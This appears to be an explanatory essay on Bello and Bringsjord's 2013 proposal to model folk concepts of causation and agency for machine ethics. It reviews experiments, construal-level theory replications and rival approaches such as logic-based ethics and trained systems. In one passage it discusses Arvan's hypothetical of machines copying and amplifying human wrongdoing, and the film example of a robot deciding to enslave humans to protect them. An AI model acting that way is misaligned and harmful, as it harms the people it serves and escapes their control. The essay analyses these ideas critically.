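Another experiment compared John with a computer called VQ5T. Each could stop electric shocks to a rat by moving a hand, but everything in the computer's software, and all of John's thoughts and desires, counted against moving it. Asked whether the hand could still move, students gave average ratings of 2.48 for the computer and 4.85 for John. If they do think a person can act against everything in his own mind, a faithful model of their thinking has to include that idea, even though the program running the model has no such freedom.

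An earlier experiment by the same two philosophers measured how a vivid crime affects judgements of moral responsibility. Participants read about a deterministic world called Universe A. Of those asked in general terms whether a person there could be fully morally responsible, 14 per cent said yes. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary, and 72 per cent of them said that he was fully morally responsible.

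### What psychological distance is meant to add

Psychological distance is how far away something feels in time, space, likelihood or social relation. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal-level theory, which Bello and Bringsjord cite in its 2010 form, holds that people think more abstractly about things that feel further away. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

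Bello and Bringsjord suggest that mindreading and this way of organising knowledge might together explain "a significant portion of the variance" in people's intuitions about the case. The rest of this paragraph is a reconstruction from the theories they combine, and their program may differ in its details. Someone who thinks about the startled blink from close up simulates being John, and in that simulation being frightened is separate from choosing. Fright, not choice, moved the eyelid, so John, as the one who chooses, did not cause the blink. Someone who thinks about the crash from further away has a less detailed picture, in which John, his arm and its nerve are a single thing that knocked over a glass, so it is natural to say that John caused the noise. The mindreading model already allows for distance, since its simulated worlds can concern another person, another time or a situation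 that isn't real.

The difficulty with this is that the noise comes a moment after the twitch and in the same room, so it is hardly more distant in time or space, and John is no more of a stranger. The difference is in how much of the scene people consider, which could make their thinking more abstract without making anything feel further away.

The results for Universe A also seem to be the opposite of what the model predicts. Most people denied responsibility when asked the abstract question and affirmed it when asked about the concrete murder. With John's arm, the detailed view made people deny that he was the cause. A single scale from concrete to abstract can't produce both results unless something else also affects the answers. Anger at Bill might be that other influence, and Knobe and Nichols mention the emotional force of such stories as a possible factor. The questions also differ,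 because a person can cause something without being morally responsible for it.

### A simpler explanation from the word "cause"

Cossara (2012), in *Cognitive Science, Moral Responsibility and the Self*, argues that we don't need a theory of the self to explain these answers. A blink that signals to a friend is a voluntary action, while a startled blink is an involuntary movement, and people naturally say that John caused only the voluntary one. They distinguish withdrawing a hand from trembling in the same way.

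The judgement about the crashing glass depends on how people use the verb "cause". They say that a person caused an event inside the body only if the person acted voluntarily, but they use the word for events outside the body whether or not the act was voluntary. It would be odd to say that a woman causes her own heartbeat, but not that she accidentally caused a glass to fall. John can therefore cause the noise without causing the twitch, and "John" means the same man in both cases.

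Cossara's rule is simpler than a self whose boundaries move, and it fits most of the ratings. He does not apply it to the hand that trembled at the thought of a promotion, although it implies that John didn't cause the trembling. His account also doesn't explain why people use the word this way. A shifting idea of the self could be part of the reason, in which case both accounts might be true. But a robot that only has to predict whom people will name as the cause of a spill might do as well with Cossara's rule as with an elaborate simulation.

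An experiment could help separate the two explanations by varying the distance while keeping the event the same. Participants might read that John's arm will twitch tomorrow or in ten years, or that John is a close friend or a stranger. If distance broadens people's idea of John, they should agree more readily in the distant versions that he causes the twitch. On Cossara's account, their answers should not change, because the twitch is still an involuntary movement of his own body.

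### How much the model explains

Bello and Bringsjord described the theory of psychological distance as "well-established". That was a fair description of the published record at the time, and a 2015 review of earlier experiments found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstract thinking. A later reanalysis of the same experiments corrected for bias in the published results and put the effect near zero.

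Calderon and colleagues then tested the theory in 78 laboratories with 11,775 participants, using a questionnaire that measures how abstractly people think about actions. For distance in time, the difference between the near and far groups was 0.92 standard deviations in the original study and 0.08 in the repeat. For distance in space, it fell from 0.55 to 0.04. Likelihood made a difference of 0.03. Social distance had an effect of 0.27 opposite to the predicted direction, but this disappeared once the researchers allowed for how positive the possible answers sounded.

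A commentary on this project, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, defends the theory. It criticises the project for including inattentive participants and non-native speakers of the study's language, and for using weak or confusing ways of creating distance. It also reports a reanalysis and a new study that both found an effect of distance in time. The dispute isn't over, but the theory now supports the 2013 model much less than it seemed to. Researchers already disagreed about how the theory applies to morality. *Construal levels and moral judgment* (Gong and Medin, 2012) found more extreme moral judgements when people thought concretely, whereas an earlier study by Trope, Liberman and Tal Eyal had found more extreme judgements of distant behaviour.

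The ratings that Knobe and Nichols collected do not depend on any of this. Bello and Bringsjord could drop distance from the model and start from how much detail a person considers, but they would then need separate evidence that detail has the effects they want.

The mindreading part of the model was built to explain children's mistakes about cookies and chocolate, not to fit the case of John's blink, and this counts in its favour. If the same mechanism also helps to produce adults' judgements about causes, that is some reason to think people use it both for mindreading and for judging causes.

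To explain variance in the statistical sense, however, a model has to produce numbers that researchers can compare with people's ratings. Polyscheme's grades of evidence could be converted into numbers, but somebody would have to decide where "very likely" falls on a scale from 1 to 7. The bee experiment has only four averages, so a poor model could fit them well if the conversion were chosen to suit them. Averages also hide differences between people. If one participant gives the startled blink a 2 and another gives it a 5, the model can explain the difference only with an independent measure of how each pictured John.

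Bello and Bringsjord call their results "initial", and their conclusion is mostly about method. They conclude that studying folk concepts can teach researchers about cognitive architecture, and that a model of the architecture can help them interpret such studies more systematically. Their model supports that conclusion by making a loose idea about close and distant views testable. It does not yet show that people's judgements about John come from the process it describes.

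## Reception, objections and the points in dispute

The 2013 proposal seems to have had little influence on machine ethics. The introduction to its journal issue contains a short paragraph on it, but at least two later reviews of relevant work omit it. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field's technical work and covers Bringsjord's later work in logic, but doesn't cite the proposal. *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* (Hajdas, 2025) reviews nine programs that handle moral questions with a cognitive architecture or something similar, but not the 2013 model. Hajdas wrote this bachelor's thesis alone in ten weeks and may have missed it.

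The general idea came up again in 2022, when Awad, Levine and colleagues complained in *Computational ethics* that AI ethics often lacked the perspective of cognitive science. They proposed describing human moral judgement precisely enough to program it. The paper's twenty authors include Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who in 2007 had stressed the expertise of ethicists. Researchers still had to make this case nine years after Bello and Bringsjord did, which suggests that few people had acted on the earlier plea.

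Awad and colleagues add a procedure for correcting ordinary judgements. Suppose a program for allocating donated kidneys gives priority to patients in good general health. Researchers may then discover that this disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses. They revise the principle and test it again until it fits people's considered judgements. They may also reject an intuition that conflicts with the principle, even if most people share it.

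### What Bello and Bringsjord did next

Bello continued to work with cognitive architectures and helped to develop ARCADIA, in which attention has a central role. In 2023 he and the psychologist Bertram Malle published a chapter on computational approaches to morality. One of the nine programs in Hajdas's review uses ARCADIA to model self-control. Its agent has to decide which of two coloured keys to fetch and take back to base. This task is very different from judging a nurse's mistake, and the researchers acknowledged that they had heavily simplified it and hand-coded much of the agent's behaviour.

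Bringsjord returned to proofs in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023), where he and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu set out a method they call the Four Steps. As in Bringsjord's 2006 work, people choose an ethical code and a theorem prover works out what it requires. In the new method, engineers also build this reasoning into the machine's operating system, so that every program has to comply with it, before they install the whole system in a robot.

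The logic can express much more than before, including what an agent knows, believes, intends and feels. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu report no serious misgivings about the Four Steps, but they admit that the main ethical theories contradict one another and that they have no finished method for choosing among them. They also worry that a more powerful unethical machine could easily defeat theirs.

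They then state as a theorem that artificial moral agents already exist, which follows from three definitions. An artificial agent is anything artificial that maps what it perceives to actions, a moral agent is one capable of the Four Steps, and free will concerns what a system could do in its circumstances, even if its programming determines that it won't. Their co-authors Vivek Nallur and Louise Dennis accept that the theorem follows but doubt that the definitions capture what most writers mean by a moral agent. In 2013 Bringsjord had treated the lack of agreement about free will and agency as a reason to study folk concepts, but ten years later he dealt with it by stipulating definitions.

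Nallur and colleagues do not reconcile the two approaches. They cite the 2013 paper in a footnote, as an example of Bringsjord's collaborations with people who have firm views of their own. They don't explain there how Bringsjord got from the pessimism of 2013 to promising "a morally correct machine". He may have given up on explanations that ordinary people could follow, but he doesn't say so. Bello and Bringsjord were still collaborating in 2018, when they published a chapter with Govindarajulu on axioms for consciousness.

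Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's freight yard example shows where the approaches could be combined. A runaway train is about to destroy five robots, and another robot can divert it so that it destroys only one. The company has installed in the robot the doctrine of double effect, which roughly permits a harm if it is an unintended side effect of trying to prevent something much worse. The robot therefore flips the switch.

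The doctrine's verdicts depend on what counts as intended. Dennis gives the example of a smart home that turns on the lights so that a family can get out at night. The program might class the use of electricity as a harm, so engineers have to specify either that it is unintended or that it isn't harmful. Ordinary people draw this line in an odd place. Most of them called the harm done by Knobe's chairman intentional, though it was a side effect, so a robot that classed every side effect as unintended would disagree with them. Bringsjord could reply that they are mistaken, and he does claim that his machines reason about ethics in more depth than most people can. But a company that installs the doctrine should know that its staff may understand "intended" differently.

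### Should a machine share people's inconsistencies?

People change their minds about a disease programme when someone describes its results as lives saved rather than deaths. A machine that learned from them might do the same, but Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, expects much worse. He argues that a machine that models human behaviour will learn our wrongdoing too, including theft and murder, and will probably magnify it because it would predict and plan better than we do. His evidence is thin, mostly science fiction films and the chatbot Tay. Tay was trained to imitate talk rather than good conduct, but Arvan answers that choosing the wrong thing to imitate is the danger.

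Arvan doesn't think writing the rules by hand is any safer. If a robot must never use force on anyone who is not attacking somebody, it can't drag a man off an unsafe bridge. If its designers let it interpret its rules freely, it may decide, like the computer in the film *I, Robot*, that protecting humans from harm means enslaving them. So he proposes building in a psychological process he calls mental time-travel. The machine would imagine possible pasts and futures from different people's perspectives and try to stay within the range of interpretations the moral community has negotiated.

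Arvan's proposal is surprisingly close to Bello and Bringsjord's. Their model also simulates other people and other times, and they were interested in the process behind moral judgements. Arvan objects to copying what people do, which is compatible with copying how they think. He expects machines to carry out the process more reliably than we do because they have more processing power. That would help if people are inconsistent because they run out of time or attention, but not if the inconsistency comes from the way they imagine a situation, because a faster machine would reach the same inconsistent answers sooner.

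Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, give a more precise argument against imitation. They start from the fact that nobody can consider everything. An agent has to decide how many people and relationships to keep track of, which they call breadth, and how many steps ahead to follow the consequences, which they call depth. In their simplest model the two compete for a fixed budget B:

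αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

Here b is the number of people or groups plus the number of relationships between them, H is the number of steps, and α, β and p are constants. The first term is the resources needed to represent the situation, and the second is the resources needed to work out what will happen. If p is 1 and the budget is large, an agent that doubles its breadth has to halve its depth.

Their example concerns an online network with two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, which spreads furthest when it starts with the connector. The scores below measure how well the network does, and scores nearer zero are better.

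| Steps considered | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions all three people, which is the worse choice by about 0.32. A machine trained to copy this moderator would make the same mistake even if it could easily look further ahead. Kanwal and colleagues conclude that designers should have machines reason about more people and more distant consequences as the machines' computing power grows.

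The example works because its authors wrote the scoring rule themselves. They assume that the machine already knows what makes an outcome good and how the network will respond, and they leave the problem of learning these things to other work. But Bello and Bringsjord started partly from disagreement about what is good, and human judgements may be among the few sources from which a machine could learn it. The framework can explain why people overlook consequences, but not why a change of wording changes their minds. In it, an agent's choice depends only on the state of the world and the budget, so two descriptions of the same disease programme must get the same answer.

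However, machines have to work with people as they are. Hajdas suggests that an agent with purely artificial moral reasoning might be more impartial but could seem alien and less trustworthy to its human colleagues. Nallur, in his part of the 2023 paper, wants machines to be able to break rules for good reasons, as people do, but denies that they must have the same architecture as a human mind. When principles conflict, his machine would follow the one that the people affected prefer.

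One of his examples is a robot that lets relatives and carers look in on an elderly patient by video. A carer may need to see the patient, who may want privacy in the bedroom. It seems sensible to ask the people involved, but their answers could also depend on how the question is framed. A daughter might say yes if asked whether she should be able to check that her mother is safe, and no if asked whether she should be able to watch her mother undress.

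Experiments by Malle, Matthias Scheutz and others, which Nallur and colleagues describe, add to the difficulty of copying human judgements. Participants read about a human or a robot that could either let four people die or save them through an action that would kill one other person. They largely agreed on what each should do. But they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing, and blamed the two about equally for acting. A robot with a perfect model of how people judge one another would therefore underestimate how much they would blame it for doing nothing.

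All this favours a machine that models people's inconsistencies without reproducing them. Such a machine could tell a health minister both that a programme will save 200 people and that 400 will die, because it predicts that either figure alone would sway her. Zhong and colleagues leave open whether machines should emulate people or follow other guidelines, and the answer may well depend on the job. A machine that represents a patient who can no longer speak may need to follow that patient's values even where they are inconsistent.

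### Is a cognitive architecture necessary?

A program trained on enough human judgements might give the same answers as people without any theory of how people reach them. Large language models have made this the obvious alternative to Bello and Bringsjord's approach, because they learn from vast amounts of text in which people praise, blame and excuse one another.

In the survey by Zhong and colleagues, about 80 per cent of the studies that draw on datasets or examples take a bottom-up approach. Nearly half of the top-down studies contain no evaluation. Most bottom-up studies test their systems, usually by checking whether the answers match what people believe, but a system that matched those beliefs perfectly would also match people's prejudices. Most of the training examples are in English, from people with an English-speaking background. Zhong and colleagues also mention the controversy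 in the press over Delphi, a system trained on people's moral judgements, and recommend using data only to supplement explicit principles in sensitive cases.

A high score can be misleading, as with GenEth, an older system that Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson built with the help of five ethicists. GenEth compares two possible actions by how well each satisfies duties such as preventing harm or respecting a driver's autonomy, and it learns a general rule for choosing the better one from example cases. On 24 multiple-choice questions, the ethicists' answers agreed with the system's 88 per cent of the time.

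Arvan is unimpressed because the questions were easy, such as one about a driver with a bale of hay ahead in the lane. He adds that counting agreements doesn't measure how bad the disagreements are, so even 99 per cent agreement would be unacceptable if the remaining answers were monstrous. The driving rule he quotes can also contradict itself, because any one of five conditions is enough to make an action preferable. These include staying in lane better and preventing imminent harm better. If a driver can avoid injuring a child only by leaving the lane, the rule makes staying in lane preferable to swerving and swerving preferable to staying. It therefore gives no usable answer in this case, even though it can agree with the ethicists on simple ones.

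GenEth is much smaller than a modern language model, so this failure doesn't show that trained systems in general will fail. It does show that a test should vary the wording and combine considerations that the training examples kept apart. Knobe and Nichols's stories about John would be a poor test for a language model, because its training data may include both the stories and the results. New stories with the same structure would be better.

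The evidence for cognitive architectures has its own problems. The nine programs that Hajdas reviewed use nine different architectures and share no benchmark. Most can choose only among a few actions that the researchers wrote in advance. In one, characters in a simulated social world can hit, yield to, greet or ignore each other. In another, an agent learns not to eat apples that belong to others. Hajdas excluded studies that used neural networks, so the review can't show whether a trained system would have done as well.

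The best result in the review comes from a study by Shane Bretz and Ron Sun, who used the Clarion architecture to compare two explanations of how people judge versions of the trolley problem. In one version a bystander pushes a person onto the tracks, and in another the person falls when the bystander presses a button. Their first model, which treats moral judgement as a conflict between quick emotion and slower reasoning, reproduced some of the human results but failed on the less personal dilemmas. Their second model, which gives motives the main role, reproduced all the major patterns in both ratings and response times.

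This is what Bello and Bringsjord hoped an architecture would provide. A program that merely matched the ratings would not have shown which explanation was better. Sun developed Clarion, and the successful model is based on Clarion's own theory of motivation, so the comparison would be more convincing if other researchers repeated it. The benefit is mainly to psychology, because a hospital that needs a robot to predict complaints has no reason to care how the robot does it, as long as the predictions also hold in unfamiliar cases.

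In the 2023 paper, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu argue that it is "mathematically impossible" to automate ethics by machine learning alone, because ethical principles are statements and machine learning has no way of expressing statements. They add that nobody can coherently call a program unfair without a definition of fairness that many professional ethicists accept. That last claim is too strong, since children complain of unfairness long before they can define it, and people generally judge fairness without consulting ethicists. The premise that machine learning can't express statements is also hard to defend, because language models can write out a principle and discuss how it applies to a case. But they may not follow the principle reliably, so Bringsjord's demand for a guarantee still has force.

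A trained system could help with Bello and Bringsjord's project. Awad and colleagues suggest applying machine learning to past decisions about who received scarce hospital beds and ventilators. This might show that doctors had been influenced by a factor absent from the official guidelines. People would then have to decide whether that factor was a sound consideration or a prejudice.

### Do human-like concepts make explanations clearer?

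The case for folk concepts rests largely on the hope that they make a machine's explanations easier to understand. Hajdas argues that agents that imitate human thinking may be easier to interpret, though they may also inherit human biases. None of the nine programs in the review tested this.

The closest thing to a test was a study in which 64 people rated how ethical, persuasive and engaging a conversational agent inspired by virtue ethics seemed. The researchers thought they had too few participants. Even thousands of participants wouldn't settle the matter, because people can find an explanation persuasive without understanding it, as most hospital staff might if a robot blamed every error on a tired nurse.

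An explanation in human terms is also different from a record of how the machine reached its decision. Researchers praise cognitive architectures for keeping such a record, but Bringsjord's theorem provers keep one too. In his system, a robot can conclude that it is obligated to do something because a human has commanded it, and a checker can confirm that this step follows an approved pattern. Anyone can understand that single step, but a proof with thousands of them is useless to a worried relative, even though every step can be inspected.

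Awad and colleagues say that black-box methods undermine trust and that openness can increase it. They may be right, but more trust isn't always better. If a friendly explanation makes a nurse trust a robot that is wrong, the patient is less safe than if the nurse had found the explanation baffling.

A direct test of Bello and Bringsjord's approach would not be difficult. Participants could all watch a robot make the same decisions, and each would receive one of two accurate explanations. One would describe what people knew, intended and chose, and the other would give the costs and probabilities the robot had compared. Participants would then predict what the robot will do in a new case and say when they would overrule it. If the group given the first explanation predicted better and overruled the robot mainly when it was wrong, that would be good evidence for the approach. If that group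 liked the robot more but was no better at predicting its behavior or judging when to overrule it, the robot's designers would have reason to worry.
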